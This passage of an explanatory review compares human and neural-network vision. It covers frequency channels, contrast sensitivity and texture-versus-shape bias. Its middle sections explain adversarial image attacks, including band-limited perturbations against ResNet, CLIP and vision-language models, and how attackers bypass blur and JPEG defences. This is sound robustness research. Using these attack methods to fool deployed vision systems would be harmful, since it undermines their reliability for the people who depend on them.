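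Yin and colleagues trained their networks on filtered pictures, so the networks' accuracy shows what information the frequencies contain, not how an ordinary network uses it. Gavrikov and Keuper filtered only the test pictures. No network they tested averaged more than 9 percent accuracy on high frequencies alone, while the standard ResNet-50 kept 63 percent of its usual accuracy when low-pass filters left between 10 and 40 percent of the spectrum. Yin and colleagues' demonstration therefore doesn't establish that ordinary networks recognise objects mainly by detail invisible to people.

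Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, looked for individual pictures where detail that people can barely see decides the network's answer. They trained a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on the 32-pixel-wide pictures of CIFAR-10, then split test pictures into low- and high-frequency parts at 12 cycles per image. To a person, the low-frequency part looked almost the same as the original, and the high-frequency part was barely visible. In eight examples they selected, the network classified the original and the high-frequency part correctly but got the low-frequency part wrong.

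Wang and colleagues argue that fine detail correlates with the label in a collection of photographs, so a network can reduce its training loss by using that detail. This differs from memorising the training set because the correlation can also hold for new photographs. For the sake of argument, they assume that people perceive only the low-frequency part of an image, but this assumption is too strong because people also use fine detail to judge texture.

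Suppose a network labels a picture correctly but mislabels its low-frequency part. If the perturbation budget is larger than the distance between the two images, the low-frequency part is itself an adversarial image, so the network is not robust on that picture. This requires a large budget, because removing all the fine detail can change pixels near a sharp edge by much more than a typical limit of 8/255.

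Wang and colleagues also trained networks on just one part of each picture and tested them on ordinary pictures:

| Cutoff (cycles per image) | Accuracy after training on frequencies below the cutoff | Accuracy after training on frequencies above the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 61.7% | 20.0% |
| 8 | 71.5% | 9.2% |
| 12 | 75.2% | 10.0% |
| 16 | 77.1% | 12.8% |

Guessing would give 10 percent. All of these networks reached at least 93 percent accuracy on their training pictures, so those trained on fine detail had learned something that did not transfer to the test pictures. Wang and colleagues conclude that low frequencies generalise much better. However, the test pictures contained strong low frequencies that were missing from the fine-detail training pictures, which may explain much of those networks' failure. Yin and colleagues avoided this problem by filtering the test pictures in the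 same way as the training pictures, and found plenty of usable information at high frequencies.

The order in which a network learns gives cleaner evidence. After one pass through the training images with their original labels, Wang and colleagues' network classified about 40 percent of them correctly from frequencies up to 4 cycles per image. When the researchers shuffled the labels, so that the network could only memorise them, it learned almost nothing from those frequencies. Networks therefore seem to learn coarse structure first and add finer detail as training continues.

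### When the measures disagree

Among Gavrikov and Keuper's 48 networks, those that noise disrupted over the widest range of frequencies were generally the worst at recognising objects in high-pass pictures, which keep only fine detail. The rank correlation between masking bandwidth and performance on those pictures was −0.79, on a scale from −1, when two orderings are exactly reversed, to 1, when they match. A wide masking band therefore does not show that a network makes good use of high frequencies.

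A network's sensitivity to a frequency band therefore differs from its ability to use it. Masking and attacks measure sensitivity, which matters more for adversarial images. Filtering tests whether the network has learned anything useful from the band.

### Is a wide band a defect?

A network might perform better with a narrow channel like the human one, or its wide channel might help by taking in more of the useful information. In *Characterizing critical bands and absolute efficiency of neural networks using ideal observers*, Peiris, Patel and Murray (2026) tested these possibilities by comparing 18 networks, one from each of the main families in a standard software library, with five ideal observers, the kind of program that Oruç and Landy used with letters.

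The networks' bands were about two octaves wide on average. The ideal observers were low-pass rather than band-pass. They were most sensitive to noise at the lowest frequencies, and their sensitivity fell off as 1/f, roughly as amplitude does in natural images. A narrow channel in the middle of the spectrum is therefore not the best strategy for this task, and by this standard the human channel is no better placed than the networks' channels. The networks also don't use all of the information available to them, since their sensitivity drops at low frequencies, where the ideal observers' sensitivity is greatest.

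The networks' efficiency was about 7 in 100,000. Vision scientists usually define efficiency as the signal energy an ideal observer needs divided by the energy the tested observer needs. By that definition, a network needs about 14,000 times as much energy as the ideal observer, or 120 times as much contrast, to do equally well in the same noise.

Nobody can write down the probability of every possible photograph of a dog, so a program can be ideal only for a simplified description of the pictures, such as a fixed set that it knows exactly. Knowing the candidates in advance makes the task much easier than recognising a dog in a new photograph. The networks' low efficiency shows that the noisy pictures contain a lot of information that the networks don't use, but not that any practical system could use it.

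Peiris and colleagues describe their two-octave estimate as consistent with the earlier work, but it is narrower than the bandwidth of any of Subramanian and colleagues' 76 networks. The human channel was about 1.5 octaves wide in the test with controlled picture sizes, so the difference between people and networks could be quite small. The three experiments used different pictures, categories and criteria, so subtracting one number from another would be a mistake. A measurement of people and networks with the same fine-grained noise and picture sizes is missing.

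A wide band could also be a defect if it made networks worse at recognising new kinds of pictures, and Gavrikov and Keuper found some support for this. Networks with narrower bands tended to do better on ordinary test photographs (a rank correlation of −0.72 with bandwidth) and on corrupted or unusually difficult ones (−0.76). The correlation was much weaker for sketches, cartoons and other artistic versions (−0.31). Networks with wider bands tended to do better against adversarial attacks (0.49), but this correlation disappeared when Gavrikov and Keuper left out the adversarially trained networks. The centre of the band did not correlate with any of these abilities.

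Skill with high frequencies correlated with accuracy on the corrupted and difficult pictures at 0.79, about as strongly as bandwidth did. This fits poorly with the view that networks should learn to ignore fine detail, as people supposedly do. Gavrikov and Keuper conclude that no single measure of this kind predicts how well a network generalises, and note that some of the correlations may come from quirks of ImageNet.

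### Newer models that combine vision and language

All 76 of Subramanian and colleagues' networks date from 2023 or earlier, and many are convolutional designs from the 2010s, such as VGG, ResNet and DenseNet. The networks only sort pictures into fixed categories, whereas many current systems are vision-language models, in which an image encoder turns the picture into numbers and a language model answers questions about it.

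*Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) tested eight open models of this kind, including versions of Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL and LLaVA. Each model was shown noise restricted to a narrow band of spatial frequencies and asked whether the picture contained a pattern. The threshold was the contrast at which half the model's answers were yes. The shapes of the models' contrast sensitivity curves correlated with the human curve at between 0.31 and 0.86, and no model matched both its shape and its height. Most models were less sensitive than humans at low frequencies, and some were more sensitive at high ones.

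The answers also varied with the wording of the question, so these curves depend on how the model handles language as well as on its vision. A model that tends to answer yes will seem more sensitive than it is. As with people, the frequencies a model can detect may not be the ones it uses to recognise objects.

Hernández-Cámara and colleagues therefore also tested recognition in two versions of InternVL3. They added noise to a frequency band or filtered the band out, adjusting the strength so that both changes altered the pixels by the same amount. Both impaired recognition most at the frequencies where the model's contrast sensitivity peaked, and noise impaired it more than filtering did. The results for noise and filtering agree better here than in Gavrikov and Keuper's networks, perhaps because the researchers equalised the size of the change. They did not calculate a bandwidth in octaves,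 so we can't tell whether these models have narrower channels than the older networks.

The frequencies a model uses seem to depend in large part on its image encoder. *HAFI-VLM* (2026) compares three encoders, including CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions. Each encoder had its own pattern of responses across frequencies, which depended on its design and training and hardly changed between pictures. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) reports that CLIP's gradients, which an attacker would follow, extend well into the middle and high frequencies.

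The language model can then select from what the encoder provides. *Cross-Modal Attention Acts as a Frequency Filter* (2026) reports that the question asked of a vision-language model changes which image frequencies its attention passes on. The highest band made up only 3 to 5 percent of what was passed on, and perturbations in that band did the least damage. A complete model may therefore be less sensitive to the finest detail than its encoder alone.

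Recent encoders still respond to detail that makes their mistakes unlike those of people. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) measured how much the errors of a large open version of CLIP overlapped with those of human observers on the same pictures. The score is 0 when the overlap is no greater than chance and 1 when it is complete. Blurring the model's pictures, but not the people's, raised the score from 0.28 to 0.37.

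The best blur was strong, with a standard deviation of 2.5 pixels. In a 224-pixel picture, it passes half the amplitude at 17 cycles per image, 15 percent at 28 and almost nothing at 56. It therefore removes most of the channel that Subramanian and colleagues found in people, but it makes the model's errors more like people's. One possible reason is that the people saw each picture for only 200 milliseconds, and human vision favours lower frequencies in brief displays. Another is that the measure is highest when the model is about as accurate as people, and blurring changes the model's accuracy as well as the frequencies it receives.

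## Are adversarial perturbations just high-frequency noise?

According to a popular explanation of adversarial images based on contrast sensitivity, standard networks respond to fine detail that people barely see, so an attacker can hide a perturbation there. If this is right, blurring the image should remove the perturbation and restore the correct label, as should JPEG compression, which discards some fine detail. *Guessing Smart* (2018), which proposes a black-box attack, makes the first part of this argument. It observes that most attacks produce high-frequency perturbations and that the leading defences of the time filtered out high-frequency noise. Maiya and colleagues argue that the early success of blurring and JPEG compression, mostly on CIFAR-10, made the explanation look confirmed.

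### Evidence for the explanation

Yin and colleagues attacked a standard network with projected gradient descent, subtracted each original image from its perturbed version, and averaged the spectra of the perturbations that fooled the network. The perturbations had a larger share of their energy at high frequencies than natural images, but that energy was spread roughly evenly across all spatial frequencies rather than concentrated in the highest ones.

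A perturbation with its energy spread evenly across spatial frequencies looks fine-grained next to a photograph. In a 224-pixel image, only about 6 percent of its energy is below 28 cycles per image, compared with 70 to 90 percent for a photograph. Random pixel noise has the same flat spectrum but reduces a model's accuracy far less, so the spectrum alone can't explain why a perturbation is effective.

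*Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, a more recent study of CLIP, reports that about 90 percent of the energy in the attacker's gradient lies at middle and high frequencies in every image encoder tested. The researchers also blurred 1,000 ImageNet pictures by increasing amounts and tracked how CLIP's internal description of each picture changed. The description changed gradually for clean pictures and pictures with random noise, but it changed abruptly for attacked pictures once the middle and high frequencies were gone, even when the perturbation budget was only 1/255.

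The 90 percent figure is less striking than it sounds. One of the experiments counts frequencies up to 30 cycles per image as low, and about 94 percent of all gratings in a 224-pixel image lie above that. If the same boundary applies to the 90 percent figure, even a flat spectrum would give a similar result. Better evidence comes from comparing perturbation budgets. Attacks confined to low frequencies needed a budget of 16/255 to damage CLIP as much as high-frequency attacks did with 2/255, and they left visible wavy patterns.

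### Fourier heat maps

Yin and colleagues also measured a network's sensitivity to each grating separately. They took an image X and added a single grating:

X′ = X + r · v · U(i, j).

U(i, j) is the grating with i cycles in one direction and j in the other, scaled to an L2 norm of 1. Its strength is v, and its sign is r, which is +1 or −1 at random. The grating was added separately to the red, green and blue values of many images, and the network's error rate on them was recorded. A Fourier heat map shows the error rate for each grating as a colour, with the coarsest gratings at the centre and finer ones further out.

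Standard networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet made many errors when gratings of all but the lowest frequencies were added to images. This counts against a purely high-frequency account, because the networks were sensitive to fairly low frequencies too. The published ImageNet error map covers only the coarser gratings, up to 31 cycles across the image and 31 down.

The gratings were strong. On ImageNet, v was 15.7, which changes a typical pixel value in a 224-pixel image by about 18/255, and some gratings of this strength cut accuracy to below 30 percent. A heat map therefore shows how well a network classifies images with visible stripes added. An attacker combines thousands of much fainter gratings and chooses the phase of each one, so the map is only a rough guide to the frequencies at which a network is vulnerable to attack.

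### Confining an attack to one band

A more direct test is to let the attacker use only some frequencies. Maiya and colleagues did this with the discrete cosine transform, a relative of the Fourier transform that describes an image as a sum of cosine patterns, each with a single strength and no separate phase. They computed the gradient of the loss, transformed it, set every frequency outside the chosen band to zero, and transformed it back. For an L-infinity budget, each step of the attack is then

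δ = α · sign(D⁻¹(M ⊙ D(∇L))),

where D is the transform, M is a mask with 1 inside the band and 0 outside it, ⊙ multiplies the two value by value, and α is the step size.

The sign operation puts some of the energy outside the band. Suppose the mask leaves only a grating of 10 cycles per image. Taking its sign turns every light stripe into +1 and every dark stripe into −1, which makes a square wave. Like the square waves in Campbell and Robson's experiments, it contains harmonics, here at 30, 50 and 70 cycles per image and so on. The original frequency has 8/π², or 81 percent, of the energy, and the other 19 percent is in these higher frequencies.

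Some of the fine detail in any sign-based attack comes from taking the sign of the gradient rather than from the network. An L2 attack rescales the gradient instead, so the perturbation stays within the gradient's frequency band. Maiya and colleagues found similar gradient spectra under both kinds of attack, so leakage outside that band probably doesn't account for their results.

Researchers attacked one frequency at a time and measured how far accuracy fell. A standard ResNet-18 was most vulnerable at high frequencies when trained on CIFAR-10, but at low to middle frequencies when trained on ImageNet or Tiny ImageNet, a version with 64-pixel pictures. The gradients of VGG-16, another convolutional network, differed between the datasets in the same way, and the pattern persisted when the researchers shrank the ImageNet pictures. They concluded that the frequencies of adversarial perturbations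 depend on the dataset.

"High" and "low" frequency mean different things in these experiments, which matters when comparing models with people. A CIFAR-10 picture is 32 pixels wide, so vertical or horizontal stripes cannot exceed 16 cycles per image. If the picture spans 5 degrees of the viewer's visual field, that is 3.2 cycles per degree, close to the peak of human contrast sensitivity. A "high-frequency" perturbation on CIFAR-10 is therefore at a scale people see very well.

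For ImageNet, Maiya and colleagues sorted frequencies by the 64 patterns that fit in a block of 8 by 8 pixels, the unit that JPEG uses, and called roughly the first half low. Straight stripes at 28 and at 56 cycles per image therefore both count as low in a 224-pixel picture, so the frequencies where ImageNet networks are most vulnerable may overlap with the human channel. Part of the apparent conflict with the CLIP results also comes from different labels, since 50 cycles per image is a middle or high frequency in the CLIP study but a low one in Maiya and colleagues' study.

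### Perturbations made only of coarse patterns

Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018) showed in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* that an attack can succeed without fine detail. They used a white-box method that searches for the smallest perturbation that fools a standard ResNet-50, and restricted it to the lowest spatial frequencies. The frequencies and pixel changes below follow from their settings and mean squared errors.

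| Share of the spectrum available | Finest straight stripes (cycles per image) | Typical change to a pixel value | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 112 | 1.3/255 | 100% |
| 1/64 | about 14 | 2.1/255 | 100% |
| 1/256 | about 7 | 3.2/255 | 95.5% |
| 1/1024 | about 3.5 | 3.2/255 | 56% |

When the attack was restricted to the coarsest 1/64 of the spectrum, all below the human channel, it still succeeded every time, and the changes were only about 1.6 times as large as with the full spectrum. A linear network equally sensitive to every grating would have required changes 8 times as large, the square root of 64. Under a linear approximation, this band accounts for about 40 percent of the network's squared sensitivity. Consistent with this, random noise confined to the band fooled ResNet-50 more often than noise of the same total strength spread over all frequencies.

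On CLIP, by contrast, coarse perturbations did as much damage as fine ones only when the perturbation budget was eight times larger. The two experiments used different networks, norms and measures of damage, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from CLIP itself.

Restricting an attack to coarse patterns also shrinks the space it has to search, which could help it regardless of frequency. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, controlled for this by giving the attacker the same number of frequencies each time, taken from the low end, the middle or the high end of the spectrum, or chosen at random. Low-frequency attacks did best of the four in every setting. Against NASNet, a standard ImageNet network, they were still weaker than attacks that could use the whole spectrum, so the network evidently has weaknesses at finer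 scales too.

### What determines the spectrum?

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness*, found that the frequencies of adversarial perturbations depend on the frequencies a network relies on as well as on the dataset. They compared the average perturbation spectra of networks with the same design and dataset that relied on different frequencies. When a network was trained only on low-pass images, the energy of the perturbations against it was concentrated in the frequencies the filter let through. Adversarial training also moved the energy towards low frequencies.

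The researchers then split each perturbation made to fool a standard network into a coarse part and a fine part, and added each part to the original picture. Both parts caused errors, but the fine part caused more on CIFAR-10 and the coarse part caused more on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories. Picture size can't explain this difference because it is the same in both datasets, but the categories and what distinguishes them might.

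Huang and colleagues propose that an attack concentrates on the frequencies to which the network is most sensitive. This matches the arithmetic of a single neuron, for which the most damaging perturbation has energy proportional to w(f)², the squared weight at each frequency. The weights depend on which frequencies in the dataset help predict the label, and also on the network's design and training. Noise tests of InternVL3 by Hernández-Cámara and colleagues also fit the proposal.

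Even on CIFAR-10, the main source of evidence for the high-frequency account, the account fits convolutional networks much better than vision transformers. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, ran clean and attacked pictures through low-pass filters and gradually let in finer detail. Convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 did about equally well on both kinds of picture when only coarse detail remained, and a gap opened as the finer detail returned. For vision transformers, accuracy on the attacked pictures was already 10 to 20 percentage points lower than on the clean ones when only low frequencies were present.

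A perturbation's frequencies also depend on the method of attack, as Yin and colleagues warned. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) describes an attack that changes the compressed code from which a generative model produces an image. The model's decoder turns changes in the code into smooth changes in the image, so the perturbation's energy is concentrated near the lowest frequencies. Perturbations from attacks that changed the pixels directly had more energy at higher frequencies.

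### Attacks on a 2025 vision-language model

In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) ran band-limited attacks on Qwen3-VL-2B, a small open model. Filtering the perturbation after each sign step, rather than before it as Maiya and colleagues had done, kept most of its energy inside the band. On 400 pictures with a budget of 8/255, 79 percent of low-frequency attacks succeeded, as did 82 percent of high-frequency attacks and 81 percent of unrestricted ones.

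With 400 pictures, each of these percentages has a standard error of about 2 points, so the three kinds of attack did equally well. Either half of the spectrum is therefore enough to fool the model. Because a budget this large lets almost any attack succeed, these results don't show which half needs the smaller perturbation. A smaller budget, like the 2/255 used on CLIP, might reveal a difference.

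There is also reason to be cautious about the test itself, because random noise changed about half of the model's answers, whichever band it was in. Shifting a picture sideways or up and down changed only 6 percent. Some of the attacks' success may therefore come from the model's general fragility to noise rather than from well-chosen perturbations.

### Why blurring and compression fail

Removing high frequencies helps against an attacker who did not expect it. Chen and colleagues computed perturbations for standard convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and then blurred the attacked pictures. The best amount of blur raised accuracy from zero to about 40 percent. They take this as a sign that filtering can effectively reduce the networks' vulnerability, but the networks still got most of the pictures wrong.

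A blur strong enough to remove the perturbation also removes detail the network uses to classify pictures. Huang and colleagues' standard ResNet-18 labelled 94.4 percent of clean CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, but only 46.7 percent when a filter removed everything above about 8 cycles per image. With a weaker blur that kept frequencies up to about 10 cycles per image, accuracy on clean pictures was 80.6 percent, but this blur would also leave more of the perturbation in the picture.

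Results for CLIP are similar. According to *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, low-pass filtering raised accuracy on attacked ImageNet images from 0 to 30.5 percent at a budget of 1/255, but lowered accuracy on clean images from 63.9 to 58.1 percent. On datasets that require fine distinctions, such as between pet breeds or car models, accuracy with filtering was only 11.3 percent against a stronger attack with a budget of 4/255.

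An attacker who expects the filter can do much better, because the filter and the network together form another network with its own gradient. For a single neuron, a filter that multiplies each frequency by H(f) changes the weight w(f) to H(f) · w(f). The gradient is then zero at the frequencies the filter blocks, so the attack puts its energy into those that pass. The filter makes the neuron harder to fool, but often not by much. If the neuron was equally sensitive to all gratings and the filter passes one sixteenth of them, the attacker needs a perturbation with 4 times the L2 norm. If the neuron was more sensitive to coarse gratings, as ResNet-50 seems to be, the increase is smaller.

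Guo and colleagues tested whether coarse, low-frequency noise could get past JPEG compression in a black-box attack. The attack starts from an image that the network already gets wrong and moves it step by step towards the original, checking each time that the network is still wrong. When each step used noise of all frequencies, compression stopped the attack from making progress. When the steps used only coarse noise, the attack succeeded and brought the typical difference from the original down to about 8/255 within 30,000 queries, without any information about which defence was in use. Reducing the number of brightness levels in the image failed as a defence in the same way.

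Sharma and colleagues attacked the four best defences from a 2017 competition. All four cleaned up each picture before passing it to an adversarially trained network. One smoothed the picture, and the winner used a trained denoiser. The denoiser added nothing to the network's own protection against low-frequency perturbations.

Defences that block some frequencies, such as blurring, should be expected to fail, because Yin and colleagues' heat maps show that a standard network is fragile at every frequency except perhaps the very lowest. The attacker can use the frequencies that remain. Maiya and colleagues also object to the reasoning behind these defences. Blurring may restore some correct answers, but this is weak evidence that perturbations are mainly high-frequency. The natural check is unreliable, because it involves removing the low frequencies instead to see whether that restores fewer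 correct answers. Low frequencies carry much of the information about the label, so removing them causes errors whether or not the image was perturbed.

### What contrast sensitivity can explain

Contrast sensitivity helps explain why people fail to notice some perturbations. A grating that changes pixel values by up to 4/255 on a mid-grey background has a contrast of about 3 percent, if brightness is proportional to pixel value. A viewer whose contrast threshold is 0.5 percent at 4 cycles per degree will easily see the grating at that frequency, but it is almost invisible at 40 cycles per degree.

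The same effect appears in photographs. Sharma and colleagues describe unrestricted perturbations with an L-infinity budget of 16/255 as imperceptible, but low-frequency ones with the same budget as clearly visible. The budget is therefore a poor measure of what people can see.

Coarse perturbations can also go unnoticed if they are weak enough. Guo and colleagues describe all the perturbations in the table above as imperceptible, and Maiya and colleagues say the same of low-frequency perturbations on ImageNet with a budget of 4/255. Neither group tested this with viewers. Such perturbations are probably hard to see because their energy is divided among many faint gratings, which the photograph's own strong low frequencies mask. Sensitivity measured on a plain grey screen overestimates what people can see in a busy picture.

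Contrast sensitivity can't explain why people still identify an image correctly when they can see the perturbation. Sharma and colleagues' low-frequency perturbations were visible, but the standing woman in their example was still recognisable. Yin and colleagues added single gratings with a norm of 24, strong enough to cover an ImageNet picture in obvious stripes. Some of these gratings cut a standard network's accuracy to below 10 percent, while the object remained recognisable. Both groups relied on their own judgment of a few pictures, but most viewers would probably agree with them.

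The masking experiments suggest that if a perturbation within a budget of 8/255 affected people only as random noise does, it would be too weak to change their answers at any frequency, whether or not they could see it. That budget allows a standard deviation of at most about 0.03, even if all of the perturbation's energy lies inside the human channel. At 28 cycles per image, Subramanian and colleagues' participants tolerated noise of 0.08, even in low-contrast photographs, while ResNet-50 tolerated only about 0.03.

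## Does a preference for texture over shape explain the mismatch?

Contrast sensitivity can't explain why people often name the object in a perturbed photograph correctly even when they can see the perturbation. Perhaps people and networks rely on different kinds of evidence. If people recognise a cat by its outline and a network recognises it by its fur, many small pixel changes could disturb the pattern of the fur and leave the outline intact. The best-known test of this idea uses pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another.

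### The cue-conflict experiment

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 cue-conflict images, each with the shape of one object and the surface texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, in 16 everyday categories. For man-made objects, the texture picture often showed many of the objects together, such as bottles side by side. They combined the pictures by style transfer, which adjusts an image until a trained network's features match the layout of one picture and the texture statistics of another.

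Ten people saw each image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern that limited further visual processing. They then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 category icons. The instructions did not mention shape or texture and said there was no right or wrong answer. Four networks classified the same images. All four had correctly classified every source photograph, so they could recognise each shape and texture on its own.

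Shape bias is the number of answers that match the shape divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture. It excludes all other answers. The experimenters also left out the 80 images whose shape and texture came from the same category.

Shape bias, the share of decisions based on shape rather than texture, was 95.9 percent for people, 42.9 percent for AlexNet, 31.2 percent for GoogLeNet, 22.1 percent for ResNet-50 and 17.2 percent for VGG-16. When an image combined a cat's shape with an elephant's texture, people nearly always labelled it a cat, while ResNet-50 usually labelled it an elephant.

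In a control experiment, ten other people were told to ignore the shapes and name the textures. They still showed a substantial shape bias, so people seem to find it hard to use texture in these pictures even when they try. The pictures' small size may have contributed. They were 3 degrees wide, which puts a grating of 56 cycles per image at about 19 cycles per degree, where human contrast sensitivity is far below its peak.

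Geirhos and colleagues then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of random paintings. This mostly preserved the objects' outlines but made texture useless for predicting the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these stylised images had a shape bias of 81 percent, so the network's design does not force it to prefer texture.

Training on ordinary ImageNet pictures does little to make a network learn more than texture. Geirhos and colleagues tested a network whose units each respond to only a 9 by 9 pixel patch, too small to contain the shape of most objects. The correct label was among its top five predictions for 70 percent of ordinary ImageNet pictures. When the network was trained and tested on stylised pictures instead, the figure was only 10 percent.

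The ResNet-50 trained on stylised pictures made fewer errors than a standard one on pictures with noise or low contrast, but more on blurred pictures. Over a standard set of 15 corruptions, its average error score was 77.3, compared with 76.7 for the standard network. Training on stylised and ordinary pictures together lowered the score to 69.3. A large rise in shape bias therefore did not improve robustness on average, and the gain from mixed training may come as much from the variety of the pictures as from shape bias.

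### Where does the preference come from?

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested whether texture is easier than shape for convolutional networks to learn. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 from scratch on ambiguous images, using either the shape or the texture as the correct label. One set consisted of large letters built from small copies of another letter, so that "shape" and "texture" differed only in scale. Both networks learned the large letters at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet needed less data and training time for the large letters.

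The usual way of preparing training pictures mattered more. To add variety, trainers commonly cut a random piece out of each photograph, sometimes as small as 8 percent of its area, and enlarge it. Such a piece often contains the object's texture but only a fragment of its outline. When Hermann and colleagues always used the centre of the photograph instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5 to 28.4 percent.

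They then combined larger random pieces with colour distortion, blur and noise, and trained for longer. Shape bias rose to 62.2 percent without any stylised pictures, but accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 76.6 to 71.1 percent. Changing the network's design or its training objective had much smaller effects. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision*, a 2025 paper, also points to training data, specifically data that imitate how human sight develops.

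The preference for texture is not limited to networks trained on ImageNet, since Geirhos and colleagues found a similar bias in a network trained on Open Images, another large collection of photographs. Hermann and colleagues found that a network's later layers contain more information about shape than its answers reflect. A network with a low shape bias may therefore still detect shape, even though texture has more influence on its answer.

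### Do narrow channels make networks prefer shape?

Subramanian and colleagues measured the shape bias of the same 76 networks whose frequency channels they had mapped with noise. Most chose the shape for only 10 to 20 percent of the cue-conflict images. The exceptions were mainly vision transformers and very large convolutional networks.

Networks with narrower channels tended to have a stronger shape bias, and people, with the narrowest channel, had the strongest. Bandwidth alone explained 29 percent of the variance in the networks' shape bias (a correlation of about −0.54). Together with the channel's centre frequency and its peak sensitivity to noise, it explained 51 percent, which is a lot for three measures that describe only how noise affects a network.

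This does not show that a narrow channel causes a network to prefer shape. The most shape-biased networks also differ from the others in design, size and amount of training data, and any of these could affect both channel width and shape preference.

### Shape is not simply low frequency

Shape can't be equated with low spatial frequencies, because an object's outline is made of edges, which also contain high frequencies. This undermines the explanation that a network with a narrow channel misses texture because texture consists of high frequencies and shape of low ones. Its claim about texture has more support, since Lieber and colleagues found that people judge natural textures mainly from high frequencies.

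A sharp edge between a dark and a light area contains every spatial frequency, with amplitude proportional to 1/f. Low-pass filtering leaves a soft ramp along the contour, and high-pass filtering leaves a thin line, so a picture of a cat can still show the cat's shape after either filter.

Textures can also be coarse. Geirhos and colleagues define texture as a region whose statistics are the same everywhere, which sets no limit on its scale. For example, a row of eight bottles spanning a picture repeats at 8 cycles per image, more than two octaves below the centre of the human channel. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) leaves matching frequencies to levels of texture for future work.

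The network trained on stylised pictures was much more shape-biased than the standard network, yet blur harmed it more. If it had recognised shapes from low frequencies, blur should have harmed it less. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that it relied on sharp edges, and that the paintings used to stylise its training pictures had added a lot of high-frequency detail.

Training on edges gives a similar result. In *The Shape of Events*, Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) started with a network trained on a version of ImageNet recorded by an event camera, which registers only changes in brightness and so mostly captures contours. They then trained a second network on ordinary photographs to match the first network's outputs as well as predict the correct labels. The second network had a markedly stronger shape bias than one trained only on photographs and labels.

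The event recordings had relatively more fine detail than ordinary ImageNet photographs. The energy of a grating fell with frequency as 1/f^1.48 in the recordings and as 1/f^2.46 in the photographs. When energy is summed within each octave, it rises by about 43 percent from one octave to the next in the recordings and falls by about 27 percent in the photographs. A network can therefore learn to prefer shape without being trained on coarse pictures.

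A channel's bandwidth also leaves out phase, which carries much of an object's shape. Baker, Wilder and Elder (2024) found in *Differential sensitivity of humans and deep networks to the amplitude and phase* that people and networks use phase differently. They described the outlines of animal silhouettes as sums of waves that run around the contour. Each wave's frequency measures how often the outline bends, not how fast brightness varies across the image. The researchers either removed the waves above a cutoff or kept their amplitudes and randomised their phases.

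The 68 human observers did slightly worse with random phases than with the waves removed, while the three networks did significantly better. When the researchers replaced the amplitudes with typical values that gave no clue to the animal, the two transformers among the networks did worse. They had therefore been extracting information from the amplitudes alone, in effect treating the outline as a kind of texture.

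### Is the cue-conflict test fair?

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) raise three objections to the original experiment. The "texture" in cue-conflict images often includes colour and recognisable parts of objects. It also fills the background, so it takes up more of the picture than the shape does. Finally, the human participants answered by clicking on icons of object outlines, which may have nudged them towards shape.

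Independent evidence supports the objection about the background. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) tested 86 networks on cue-conflict images with the background texture removed. Shape bias rose about as much as it does after training on stylised pictures, although the networks had not changed.

Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time instead of setting shape against texture. They showed 20 people 50 photographs from each of 16 categories, for 200 milliseconds each, and had them choose answers from a list of words instead of icons. To disrupt shape, the researchers cut each picture into a grid of squares and shuffled them. A 3 by 3 grid disrupted the overall arrangement, and a 6 by 6 grid also broke up local shapes. To weaken texture, they smoothed the surfaces with a filter that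 mostly preserves edges. They also tested pictures without colour.

The table shows how much of their original accuracy people and networks kept.

| Observer | Shuffled, 3 by 3 | Shuffled, 6 by 6 | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
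| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Breaking up local shapes did by far the most damage to the basic ResNet-50. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this dependence. The basic network did much worse when images were broken into squares about 37 pixels wide than when the squares were about 75 pixels wide, so it seems to need structure larger than a small patch of fur but smaller than a whole animal.

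The comparison between shape and texture is uneven because, by the researchers' measures, smoothing left about 52 percent of the texture in a picture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left only about 18 percent of the shape. Shuffling would therefore be expected to reduce accuracy more. It also creates false edges between the squares, and a finer grid creates more of them. The experiment is good evidence that standard networks use shape, but weaker evidence that they use it more than texture.

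### Recognising the whole arrangement

Another objection, from Doshi and colleagues, is that shape bias is a ratio, so it rises when a network gets worse at recognising textures, even if it gets no better at recognising shapes. They wanted to measure directly how well a network uses the arrangement of an object's parts.

Visual anagrams are pairs of pictures composed of the same 16 square pieces. In one arrangement the pieces form a wolf, for example, and in another they form an elephant. Both pictures contain the same local textures, so a network needs to use the arrangement of the pieces to tell the animals apart. A generative model produced 72 pairs drawn from nine animal categories. A network scored a point only if it named both animals in a pair, which would happen by guessing about once in 81 pairs.

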